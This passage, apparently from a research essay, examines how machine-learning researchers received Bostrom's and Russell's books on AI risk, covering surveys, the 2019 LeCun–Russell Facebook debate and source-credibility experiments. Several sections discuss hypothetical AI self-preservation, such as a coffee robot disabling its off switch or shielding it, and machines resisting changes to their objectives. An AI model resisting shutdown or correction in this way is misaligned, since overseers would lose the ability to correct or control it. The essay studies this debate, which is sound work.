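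Researchers had told Khatchadourian much the same a few months earlier. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, called it "ridiculous" to discuss such things when AI was "eons away". "I am a scientist," Etzioni said. "Show me the evidence." He conceded that the field would one day have to face Bostrom's philosophical questions, but considered them too remote to think about productively.

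Even ML researchers who shared part of the worry distanced themselves from how Bostrom put it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) cited his scenario of superintelligent agents with badly specified objectives, but said that such extreme cases can lead to speculative discussions that lack precision, and cited Davis and Lawrence as critics who had noticed this. The complaint was about style, since the paper went on to discuss badly specified objectives itself, with an office-cleaning robot as the example.

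### Etzioni's poll and Russell's reply

Soon after the Phoenix conference, Etzioni collected some data himself. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for sustained contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, from a group that studies forecasts about AI, there was only one question. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, named him and his book, and asked: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows replied, or 41 percent:

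| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He combined the last two groups, which made up 92.5 percent of the fellows, and wrote that for them superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. He also printed some of the fellows' comments, which BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reproduces. One fellow expected superintelligence to take centuries. Another called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and was tempted to call him the "Donald Trump" of AI.

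Russell had answered the poll himself, choosing "more than 25 years". By Etzioni's interpretation, this made him one of the experts who saw no threat. Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They accused Etzioni of making an ad hominem attack on Bostrom and ignoring the argument of his book. Bostrom had written that his case did not depend on AI being close to a breakthrough, and he thought the dates in his own expert survey were, if anything, too early. People worry about climate change decades ahead, so a date more than 25 years away was no reason to dismiss a danger.

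Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive but not whether it would be dangerous. Bostrom had asked about danger in his survey of the hundred most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machines would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Etzioni also complained that pessimists forget the benefits of AI. Dafoe and Russell answered that nobody accuses engineers who study nuclear meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity.

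Dafoe and Russell were right about Etzioni's survey question, but their own evidence was thin. Only 29 of the hundred most cited researchers had replied to Bostrom, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. The 15 percent figure also included bad outcomes short of extinction, so it is not an estimate of the chance of extinction. Etzioni had more replies from senior researchers and a higher response rate. Dafoe and Russell joked that his headline could have said 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, but that would have overstated the result too, because a fellow who thought superintelligence possible but unlikely had to choose between "never" and a date.

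Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for quoting the Trump comparison and said that he had already apologised to Bostrom by email and that Bostrom had accepted the apology. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but still disagreed with Dafoe and Russell about many details of the argument.

In this exchange, Russell, coauthor of the field's standard textbook, told his colleagues that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument was sound and that they had not answered it. Russell's support probably made the argument harder to dismiss as an outsider's mistake. It led Etzioni to withdraw a personal attack, but there is no sign that it changed his mind about the risk.

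### Researchers who took the book seriously

Russell was not the only AI researcher to have spoken about superintelligence or its dangers. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015) lists others, to counter articles claiming that real experts were unconcerned. They include Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind; Jürgen Schmidhuber, known for his work on neural networks; and Richard Sutton, coauthor of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, picked people for their views, so the list is evidence that some respected researchers held those views, but not of how many did.

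It is also weak evidence of the effect of Bostrom's book, because many of them had reached their views before it came out. Legg had written about superintelligent machines in his doctoral dissertation. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, had taken the idea seriously since 2006, partly because of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He admitted on his website that he might be "going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles". The subject evidently embarrassed researchers well before Bostrom became its best-known advocate.

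Bostrom may have made AI risk a less embarrassing subject. Goertzel found that nearly all the main ideas in Superintelligence had appeared in earlier writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. He thought Bostrom had presented them with the rigour of a first-rate analytic philosopher, and so clearly that readers had to take them seriously. As an Oxford professor, Bostrom was also a more respectable messenger than Yudkowsky, who never went to college. Goertzel still thought that Bostrom often discussed the worst outcomes as if he had shown them to be likely, when he had shown only that they were possible.

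In January 2015 Bostrom joined AI researchers at a closed meeting in Puerto Rico organised by Max Tegmark. Someone had advised Tegmark to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights, but he told Khatchadourian that people were ready to listen by the time Bostrom's session began. Many prominent researchers signed an open letter from the meeting that called for more work on making AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk then offered ten million dollars for AI safety research, and academics applied for it. Researchers could sign the mild letter or accept a grant without agreeing with Bostrom. Conitzer received a grant and remained unsure how researchers could usefully approach superintelligence.

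Geoffrey Hinton, a central figure in deep learning, accepted more of the argument. Talking to Bostrom at the Royal Society in 2015, he said he did not expect AI before 2070 and that he was in "the camp that is hopeless", because political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Khatchadourian asked whether people could control an AI, Hinton answered that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He told Bostrom that he continued his research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

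### How much Bostrom's profession counted

Of the named critics quoted here, those who objected to Bostrom personally mostly questioned his motives or experience, and none based their argument on his being a philosopher.

| Critic | Author | Style | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, finished review | Lacks experience of deployed systems | Technical detail gives weak ideas plausibility | Intelligence, uncertainty, goals and data |
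| Davis | | | Intelligence, power and ethics |
| Goertzel | | Treats possible harms as likely | Assumes AI maximises a reward |
| Etzioni | Printed the "scare monger" remark, with an apology later for the Trump comparison | No data | Too remote to study |
| Dietterich | | No experiment to test it | Doubts an intelligence explosion |
| Vardi | | Dwells on abuse | |
| Feigenbaum | | | AI is too far off |
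| Anonymous AAAI fellow | Paid to find threats | | |

Lawrence came closest to objecting to Bostrom because of his profession, in an unfinished draft of his review from April 2016 that is also on his website. The draft opens by noting that Bostrom is a philosopher, not a social scientist or an ML researcher, yet people quote him as gospel. Lawrence then complains that Bostrom uses technical terms such as "Bayesian rational agent" too loosely, which might impress general readers but undermines his credibility with experts.

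Lawrence's finished post, from May, is a better guide to his settled view. In it he mentioned Bostrom's training in mathematics, logic and computational neuroscience, began his criticism with the definition of intelligence, and welcomed philosophers to the debate. He dropped the complaint about jargon but kept the draft's comparison with Ian Fleming, who filled his James Bond novels with convincing technical detail. He also added an example, in which Fleming gave Bond a revolver holster for an automatic pistol. Lawrence still blamed inexperience for Bostrom's account of goals and for his assumption that people can direct research like a planned journey. But he gave separate reasons for thinking each one a mistake, and readers can judge those reasons without knowing who wrote the book.

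Journalists relied on credentials more openly. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) contrasted "genuine A.I. researchers" with Gates, Musk and Hawking, none of whom worked in the field. Etzioni was much harsher about Musk than about Bostrom. He called Musk irresponsible and disingenuous in an interview with the online magazine Inverse, which also reported that he admired the work of Bostrom's institute.

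Published criticism probably understates how much it mattered to ML researchers that Bostrom was a philosopher, because people who dismissed *Superintelligence* for that reason had little incentive to read and review it. The ML researcher David Krueger later recalled that people in the field had dismissed the book as philosophy, and the complaints after the Phoenix talk were about whether Bostrom deserved to be heard. But calling the book philosophy can also be an objection to its method, and researchers who wanted experiments could have made the same objection to a speculative book by a computer scientist.

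## How ML researchers received Human Compatible

Russell's critics could not call him an outsider to AI, and most hardly mentioned his standing. They disputed many of the premises that Bostrom's critics had disputed. Russell had hoped for more, writing in the preface to *Human Compatible* that the book was for a general audience but might also help convince AI specialists to "rethink their fundamental assumptions".

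Few ML researchers seem to have reviewed the book at length. Most of the evidence about their reactions comes from endorsements, a long argument on Facebook, and one prominent critic's newspaper essay and later debates.

### Endorsements and reviews

Judea Pearl won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reasoning about probability and causes. In an endorsement printed at the front of *Human Compatible*, he said the book had made him "a convert to Russell's concerns" about controlling superintelligent machines. He added, "Unlike outside alarmists and futurists, Russell is a leading authority on AI." Pearl did not name the alarmists, but he was openly telling readers to trust Russell because of his standing in the field.

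Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun for their work on deep learning, called *Human Compatible* "essential reading" for people who care about the future. He praised the writing and described the problem as machines that do what we ask but not what we intend. He didn't mention Russell's standing or claim to have changed his mind.

Publishers ask for endorsements from people who are likely to be kind, and print the best ones. The endorsements of *Human Compatible* show that two eminent researchers were willing to lend their names to it, but not how many others would have refused. Pearl's is stronger evidence than ordinary praise because he volunteered that he had changed his mind. But he credited the book and its author together, so we can't tell how he would have responded to the same book by a philosopher. He is also better known for his work in other parts of AI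 than for deep learning. TurnTrout wrote in *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"* that he began the book curious how Russell had won such praise from two Turing Award winners.

Academic reviewers gave Russell credit for his expertise without always accepting his conclusion. In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (2020), Kanta Dihal, who led a Cambridge research project on the stories people tell about AI, called him one of the foremost academics in AI and enjoyed his jokes. She found *Human Compatible* more practical than earlier books on superintelligence, and recalled that Bostrom's passages on selecting and modifying embryos had raised eyebrows. Although she agreed that a few brilliant people should think about superintelligence, she stressed "a few", and thought that too many people were writing about it when algorithmic injustice was more pressing.

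John Gilbey, who taught in the computer science department at Aberystwyth University, was warmer. Reviewing *Human Compatible* for *Times Higher Education*, he called it timely and vivid and thought Russell had chosen a "well-argued middle ground", though he did not think it was a road map.

### The Facebook debate

The fullest record of prominent researchers arguing with Russell dates from 26 September 2019, twelve days before *Human Compatible* came out in the United States. They were responding to an argument he had been making for years, and most had probably not read the book.

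LeCun began the debate by posting a link to *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, an article he had written for Scientific American with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They did not mention Russell. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. Orangutans, they wrote, are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live largely alone and the females do not seek dominance. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems never went through it and so did not need to evolve one. LeCun and Zador were more worried about weapons, lost jobs and inequality.

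LeCun and Zador wrote that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it, which is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. They reached the opposite conclusion from his because they did not consider that a machine might try to survive in order to achieve some other goal. A commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, and said he had never seen LeCun address the point directly. Russell then made the same argument with his coffee-fetching MDP and called it "a simple mathematical observation". Bengio asked LeCun how he would respond to Russell.

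Bengio did not ask LeCun to respond to Olds, which hints that it mattered who made the argument. But Russell had also stated the argument more precisely than Olds had, so his standing and his framing may both have helped.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves LeCun's five replies:

1. Once the robot has brought the coffee, it has no more reason to protect itself, and people can turn it off.
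2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
3. Only someone "rather incompetent" would leave out a way to add new safeguards later, as societies do through education and laws.
4. Even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
5. A second machine built only to stop the first would win every time, given similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

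The first reply works only once a task is finished, so it does not help before the coffee arrives or with a goal such as making money, which has no end. The second and third replies are the core of LeCun's case. The third is weak because, as Bostrom had argued, a machine pursuing its present objective has a reason to stop people from changing that objective. LeCun thought machines would be much easier to correct than people because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly, but this is true only as long as the machine does not stop them. The last two replies concern what happens if the safeguards fail, and LeCun gave little reason to believe that people or their defensive machines would always win.

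Zador asked why disabling the human should be the best plan. He argued that a robot that attacked people would risk retaliation, and that people might build "protector robots". A robot so powerful that it had nothing to fear would have countless other ways to survive, such as putting a forcefield around its off switch. Zador concluded that killing people would almost never be the best strategy.

Russell answered by asking sarcastically whether 2 + 2 was no longer 4 because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. He said that disabling the human was the best plan in the MDP as he had defined it, and added that a robot nobody could switch off was also something he wanted to avoid. Zador replied that a better comparison was finding two numbers that add up to 4. He said the killer robot was like answering 642 and −638, which is correct but not a natural solution.

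The MDP doesn't show how often harming people would be the best plan, so Zador's comparison raises a fair question. But with his forcefield, Zador also concedes much of Russell's point, because a robot that protects its off switch has escaped human control even if it never hurts anyone.

Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, took a middle position. She agreed with LeCun that it would be odd to build a coffee robot capable of killing people without teaching it that coffee is not worth a human life. She also agreed with Russell that aligning machines with human values was not easy and still a research challenge, but she asked why anyone would build machines that were not aligned. She was more optimistic than Russell and expected that combining symbolic reasoning with machine learning would bring a solution closer.

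Russell answered, "That's what we are doing, all the time." One of his examples was a social media system that chooses content to get as many clicks as possible. LeCun replied that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, since Facebook had stopped because it had chosen the wrong objective. He said it had put that objective into a system that was not especially intelligent but was connected to billions of people for hours every day. LeCun called the story unremarkable because bad side effects had appeared and people had taken measures to correct them.

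This was Russell's most effective reply, because it used LeCun's own company as a counterexample to the claim that only stupid people would choose a bad objective. It was a weaker answer to the claim that people can correct their mistakes, because Facebook's engineers did change the objective, and the software could not stop them. The dispute was over whether they could do the same with a much more capable system.

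LeCun also wrote that existential threats to humanity have to be "explicitly designed as such". Russell asked whether anyone had designed climate change. In his view, fossil-fuel companies had pursued a fixed objective, profit, and outwitted the rest of humanity without anyone intending a catastrophe. Climate change shows that a threat on that scale can arise by accident, but it is weaker evidence about machines, because companies consist of people with their own goals.

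LeCun also objected that hardly any AI systems of the time were autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance to optimise an objective, and it then carried out its task without referring to the objective again. Machines that devised new strategies to pursue an objective existed in games and simple simulations, but nobody had a good design for one that worked in the real world. Until someone did, he wrote, the debaters were "arguing about the sex of angels". Russell answered that pursuing the wrong objective more successfully would be a problem, and that people can see this without knowing how a future system will pursue its objective. Lawrence had similarly complained that Bostrom's account of goals did not fit the systems engineers built.

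During the debate, Bengio said it came down to whether people could deal with the gap between a machine's objective and their own values. He wasn't sure they could, though he found it reasonable to think they eventually would. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success and Russell was not. A one-in-a-thousand risk would be acceptable for many products, but it is much harder to accept when failure could kill everyone. Bengio also worried that someone greedy for power might release a dangerous AI on purpose.

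### Who changed their minds

Nobody in the debate announced a change of mind. Near the end, LeCun said he thought he and Russell might agree that people cannot foresee every effect of a fixed set of incentives, so they must be able to update a machine's objectives and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a very powerful system with a wrong objective that could not be changed. This clarified the disagreement, but LeCun had conceded little, because his third reply already assumed that people would update the objectives.

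Zador accepted that value alignment was important and unsolved but still called killer robots a distraction from more serious issues, and Russell did not withdraw any of his claims.

Bengio gave Russell the most encouragement. He told LeCun that it was hard to completely deny that future systems might foil people's attempts to give them safe objectives, and that it was not too early to think about the issue. He also liked Russell's idea of machines that are uncertain about what might hurt people and so act cautiously. But he believed such machines were "not for tomorrow", and he sided with LeCun against the Terminator scenarios in the media.

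Alex Turner (TurnTrout) reviewed the debate more than a year later. He wrote that he did not think people had "significantly changed their minds", and that the exchange was not particularly illuminating. Turner had worked at Russell's centre and often agreed with Russell and Bengio, so his criticism did not come from hostility to them. Still, people who argue in public under their own names have more reason than most to stand firm, and the thread does not show how the debate affected researchers who only read it.

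At a debate in Toronto in June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, while LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). In May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), LeCun called doom narratives about AI and jobs "extremely destructive".

Russell made the same argument to Bengio and LeCun, both pioneers of deep learning, in the same thread. So neither Russell's standing nor his framing can by itself explain why only Bengio later took up the cause. In 2023, Bengio said ChatGPT had played a large part in changing his mind.

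### Mitchell's case against the book

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, criticised *Human Compatible* in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, an essay based partly on her own new book on AI and published in the *New York Times* on 31 October 2019. She began with one of Russell's examples, in which people tell a superintelligent climate-control system to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, and it decides to reduce the human population to zero. She thought the example contradicted itself because the machine was supposed to be far better than people at "general wisdom and social skills", a phrase from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, yet it had no common sense.

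Mitchell argued that human intelligence is an integrated system that is hard to separate from emotions, desires and a sense of self. Even the biases that look like defects may be part of what makes people generally intelligent, since intelligence evolved largely to help them live in groups. She expected that a machine with general intelligence, if people ever build one, would take many decades or even centuries. She argued that such a machine would develop its objectives along with its other abilities by living in human society, rather than having an objective inserted, and that its common sense and social judgment would restrain how it pursued its goals.

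She borrowed an illustration from Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". Neurons carry out complicated calculations, but people can't use them directly to add up a grocery bill. Similarly, a thinking machine might not have conscious access to the fast circuits it runs on. But even if Hofstadter was right, the machine could use a calculator, as people do, so the illustration is weak evidence that a superintelligence would have human limitations.

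The usual reply is that a machine can understand what people value without caring about it. Russell had already made this point against Brooks, and Bensinger had made it against Davis, whose objection to Bostrom was much like Mitchell's. In the article adapted from his book, Russell added that reinforcement learning algorithms accept any reward signal, so engineers can already give the same system almost any goal. Mitchell could answer that no such system had general intelligence, and that a system with general intelligence would have to acquire its goals differently. She admitted she could not prove this. Her only example of general intelligence was people, and a human upbringing does not reliably make them harmless.

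A better reply avoids the dispute over whether intelligence brings good values. Jeremie Harris, who hosted a data science podcast, suggested in an interview with Mitchell that the climate example was deliberately obvious (*Existential risk from AI*, 2021). He said the real danger was a machine that found a solution too complicated for people to see what was wrong with it. Most ways of maximizing one measurement might have disastrous side effects, and the machine could choose one without anyone noticing in time.

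Mitchell called this "a good counter-argument", but said she had not seen that kind of subtlety in Russell's arguments. Her own example was Bitcoin. Its creators were brilliant and wanted to increase freedom and privacy, but she doubted that they had foreseen its effect on the environment. She said machines could cause harm in the same way, and some already had, as when automated trading contributed to a sudden stock market crash. She still objected to the idea of superintelligence, and thought it much more dangerous to give autonomy to machines that were not intelligent at all.

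Melanie Mitchell's disagreement with Russell was partly about the meaning of "intelligence". The two had debated whether the quest for true AI was one of the great existential risks of the time (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021). The Computing Community Consortium, on whose council Mitchell sat, quotes Russell's warning that AI needs a new foundation and that nobody knows "how long we have left". *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* reports that Mitchell would not call a machine superhumanly intelligent if it burned up all the energy in the universe to do a simple task. According to this post, Russell used "intelligence" to mean the power to shape the future in pursuit of many different goals, while Mitchell used it to mean something closer to being friendly and helpful.

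Mitchell defined intelligence in a way that made a superintelligence safe more or less by definition. But people could build a machine that was powerful in Russell's sense and unintelligent in hers, and she had told Harris that unintelligent machines with autonomy were the greater threat. She and Russell still disagreed about whether such a machine could become powerful enough to threaten humanity. Mitchell thought a machine without common sense would fail at too many things, while Russell thought it could succeed at enough of them to be dangerous.

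David Leslie had made a similar objection in *Nature* on 2 October, before the book went on sale in the United States. His review, *Raging robots, hapless humans*, discussed Russell's thought experiment about a machine that asphyxiates humanity to make the oceans less acidic. Leslie wrote that he struggled to find any intelligence in it. He was also unconvinced that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. Leslie was an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, and Russell's standing did not stop him from challenging Russell on what machines could do. His review shows how a leading science journal presented the book to its readers, but it is not evidence of what ML researchers thought, because Leslie was not one.

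### Russell's standing and his bluntness

None of these critics dismissed Russell for lack of expertise. When they mentioned him personally, they praised his authority, complained about his manner or grouped him with Bostrom.

| Respondent | Author | Style | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl | A leading authority, unlike "outside alarmists" | A delightful read | Says he is a convert |
| Bengio | | Beautifully written | Takes the problem seriously and likes uncertain objectives |
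| LeCun | Says Russell called him stupid | | Engineers will add safeguards and update them |
| Zador | | Sees killer robots as a distraction | The harmful solution is unlikely |
| Rossi | | | Alignment is hard, but she is optimistic |
| Mitchell | Groups him with Bostrom | Compares the scenario to science fiction | Intelligence cannot be separated from common sense |
| Leslie | | | Doubts that superintelligence will arrive |
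| Dihal | One of the foremost academics in AI | Clear and funny | Other harms are more pressing |

Bostrom's named critics had also focused on his claims, so Russell's standing affected the published criticism less than one might expect. It may have mattered more to researchers who never wrote about either man. Some deep learning researchers associated Russell with an older kind of AI, and LeCun came closest to questioning his expertise when he argued that the standard model did not describe how current systems worked. But LeCun's objection was about the systems, and he gave reasons for it.

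Despite Russell's textbook and technical proposals, Mitchell treated his argument as an extension of Bostrom's and called writers like them the "superintelligentsia". The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019), a report on the Facebook debate, likewise described the coffee robot as essentially Bostrom's paperclip machine. It quoted a new book by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who compared such fears to fourteenth-century people worrying about traffic accidents when better hygiene would have helped them more. That passage was not a response to Russell, but Davis had been one of Bostrom's most detailed critics in 2014, and five years later he still thought people were worrying about the wrong problem.

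Russell was accused of insulting his colleagues, a complaint that Bostrom largely avoided. In a 2017 interview with *Vanity Fair*, Russell said LeCun's claim that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation was "simply and mathematically false", and that people had explained this to LeCun "in very simple terms". Two and a half years later, in the Facebook debate, LeCun wrote that Russell had called him stupid, though Russell had not used that word in the passage LeCun quoted.

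Russell was just as blunt when he promoted the book. In the article he adapted from it for an engineering magazine, he accused AI researchers of "various forms of denial" and said that some of their arguments hardly deserved an answer, such as the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. He also attacked a report in which a group of AI researchers had written that superhuman robots were probably impossible. He compared them to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure, and suspected that their motive was "tribalism". In the last paragraph, he asked the field to stop its "tribal name-calling".

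Russell's bluntness probably lost him some goodwill with LeCun, but there is little sign that it lost him an ally. LeCun had rejected the argument before the interview, and he was just as blunt when he called people who would leave out safeguards "unbelievably stupid". Bengio and Rossi saw Russell being sarcastic to Zador and still discussed the problem constructively with Russell.

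## The case that the author's standing made the difference

The author's standing could have mattered most to the many researchers who never wrote about either book. Most had never studied the long-term risks of AI. When a specialist in image recognition hears that machines may escape human control, she has to decide whether the argument is worth her time, and the author's name is one of the few things she can base that decision on.

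### Why a name can count as evidence

It is often reasonable to treat a speaker's expertise as evidence. How strong the evidence is depends on how much likelier that person would be to give the warning if the danger were real than if it were not. Suppose the researcher starts by giving a 5 percent chance that the danger is serious. She thinks a leading computer scientist would be ten times as likely to warn of a real danger as of an imaginary one, because he is criticising his own field and has a reputation to lose. A philosopher who runs an institute for the study of existential risk might publish such a warning either way, so for him she puts the ratio at only 1.5. These are made-up figures, but Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

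- After the computer scientist's warning: the odds go from 1 to 19 to 10 to 19, or about 34 percent
- After the philosopher's warning: the odds go from 1 to 19 to 1.5 to 19, or about 7 percent

A researcher may give Bostrom's warning less weight than Russell's because of their standing, before she has read a page of either man's book. The AAAI fellow who called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" discounted him in the same way, but more rudely. A researcher who reads the argument and can check each step relies less on the author's name, so standing should matter most to people who never get that far.

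### The book as an artifact

Scott Alexander made a related case in his Slate Star Codex review. He called *Human Compatible* "important as an artifact", meaning it was proof that top scientists now considered AI safety worth writing books about. He thought *Superintelligence* had filled this role before, but that *Human Compatible* did it better because it was more recent and Russell was an expert in a more relevant field. Alexander could imagine his mother nodding along, partly because a famous professor had written it.

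A book by a researcher of Russell's standing can affect people who never read it. A doctoral student who wants to work on alignment can point out that Russell, whose textbook is on her supervisor's shelf, has written a book about it. The supervisor can disagree with Russell and still conclude that the topic is respectable. Russell's book also made it harder to claim, as some journalists had, that only celebrities from outside the field were worried.

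Alexander did not name any researcher whom the book affected in this way, and his mother is not an ML researcher. Pearl comes closest to being a documented case, since he called himself a convert and contrasted Russell with "outside alarmists". Alexander also gave much of the credit to how normal Russell made the danger sound, which a less famous author could have done too.

### Russell's diagnosis of tribalism

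In *Human Compatible*, Russell attributed his colleagues' resistance mainly to tribalism, an instinct to "circle the wagons" against perceived attacks on AI. He found this odd because the claim that superintelligent machines are possible is hardly an attack on AI, and he found it even odder that anyone would defend the field by predicting that it would never reach its goals.

Russell's explanation of why researchers resisted the warning doesn't imply that he would do better than Bostrom. On his account, they were reacting to the claim itself, which can sound like an attack whoever makes it. Colleagues may even resent it more from an insider, who can look disloyal. A warning from a colleague should have met less resistance only if researchers were reacting against outsiders. His explanation is also a guess about motives. He offered it to explain a single sentence in a report, and the people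 who wrote that sentence may simply have been wary of grand predictions, as Conitzer said many in the field were.

There is better evidence that academics distrusted the whole group of people who worried about AI. In *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a Transformer article about how safety researchers drifted away from universities, David Krueger of the University of Montreal says that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compares their attitude to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Russell had an advantage because he had made his name in AI before Yudkowsky founded MIRI, so he was hard to mistake for a recruit.

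### What experiments on credibility found

Psychologists have isolated messenger effects by giving people the same text under different names. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) had Yale history students read four short articles on disputed questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. For some students, the submarine article ended with the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom about 94 percent of the class considered trustworthy. For others, it ended with the name of *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper, which about 1 percent trusted. Hovland and Weiss asked the students for their opinions five days before they read the articles, immediately afterwards and four weeks later.

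| | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions correct, immediately afterwards | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| Net change of opinion towards the article, immediately afterwards | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Net change of opinion towards the article, four weeks later | 12.3% | 14.0% |

The net change is the share of cases in which a student moved towards the article's position, minus the share in which a student moved away from it. Students learned as much from a source they distrusted as from one they trusted, but at first they were less willing to accept the distrusted source's conclusion. Four weeks later this difference had disappeared. Hovland and Weiss suggested that students had stopped connecting the content with its source.

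The main analysis covered only 61 students, and the results varied by topic. Oppenheimer's name produced a net change of 36 percent and *Pravda*'s produced none, but on the future of cinemas a gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine. Hovland and Weiss also did not test a version without a name, so they could not tell whether trusted names helped or distrusted names hurt. Similarly, even if researchers preferred Russell's book to Bostrom's because of who wrote it, Bostrom's name may have put them off while Russell's added nothing.

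In *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, Gillig and Greenwald (1974) failed in seven attempts, with 656 people in all, to reproduce the delayed gain in persuasiveness for a distrusted source. Messages from a trusted source, however, lost some of their effect over time when readers were not prepared to argue back. A famous author might therefore persuade a researcher for a few days without changing what she believes a month later.

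Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, from the 1980s, is an influential theory of when names matter. According to the model, people who are able and motivated to think about an issue judge the arguments, while people who are not rely on shortcuts, such as whether the speaker is an expert. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*, tested this by combining 53 studies with 4,502 participants. They measured how much further a credible source moved opinion than a less credible one, in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary. The average was 0.35 immediately after people read or heard the message and 0.21 at a second test, about two weeks later on average. It depended heavily on what people already thought and knew:

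| Audience | Immediately | At the later test |
|---|---|---|
| No prior opinion, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No prior opinion, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Prior opinion, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Prior opinion, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Among people who already had an opinion, the effect of knowledge was too small to distinguish from chance. The model's prediction held only for people forming an opinion for the first time.

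ML researchers know a lot about AI, but they may not have an opinion about superintelligence. Kumkale and colleagues point out that someone can know a great deal about mobile phones and have no view of a new brand. Many researchers may have had no opinion about superintelligence in 2013, when Russell chaired the Beijing panel. By October 2019, when his book came out, most had probably heard the argument and many had made up their minds. If the averages in the table applied to them, Russell's standing would have had about half as much effect then as in 2013.

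Even that is probably too generous, because these studies compared sources that readers found clearly unequal in credibility. Kumkale and colleagues left out studies in which readers did not find one source more credible than the other. An Oxford professor and a Berkeley professor are much closer in standing than *Pravda* and Oppenheimer.

Raising a source's credibility doesn't always make it more persuasive, either. *When do sources persuade*, a more recent experiment, gave people opinion articles from an invented news outlet and varied how credible the outlet looked. Making it look more credible raised trust in it for up to ten days. This seemed to make arguments on more partisan topics more persuasive, but not an argument on a less politicised one.

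### Whether experts behave the same way

Hovland and Weiss warned that people of other ages and education might respond differently from the students they studied. ML researchers have particular reasons to do so, because they can check the mathematics of Russell's coffee robot themselves and many consider themselves his equals, so his expertise adds little to their own. Scientists are also supposed to ignore rank. Richard Sutton, coauthor of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, said "There are no authorities in science" in *Turing Award Winner Richard S. Sutton in Conversation with Cam Linke* (2025).

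An experiment suggests that economists judge a statement partly by who made it. In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with statements by prominent economists. They randomly attributed each statement to a mainstream source, a source outside the mainstream, or no one. Economists agreed significantly less when the source was outside the mainstream or unnamed, even though 82 percent said that people should judge a statement only by its content.

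Javdani and Chang found a similar pattern among 2,735 economics students in 10 countries. Further training did not seem to protect them. PhD students were the most biased despite claiming to be independent, according to *Are economics students more influenced by source authority than argument substance?* (2025), a summary from IZA, the institute that issued the paper.

This experiment is the best experimental support for the view that Russell's standing helped him. It shows that names influence experts' judgments on questions in their own field, and its contrast between a mainstream economist and one from the margins resembles the contrast between Russell and Bostrom. Agreement also fell when the mainstream name was missing, which suggests that such a name makes a claim more persuasive. But the economists were judging statements, not book-length arguments, so they had less besides the name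 to go on. Economists can also infer a school of thought, and often political views, from a name in their field, while ML researchers could infer less of that kind from Bostrom's name.

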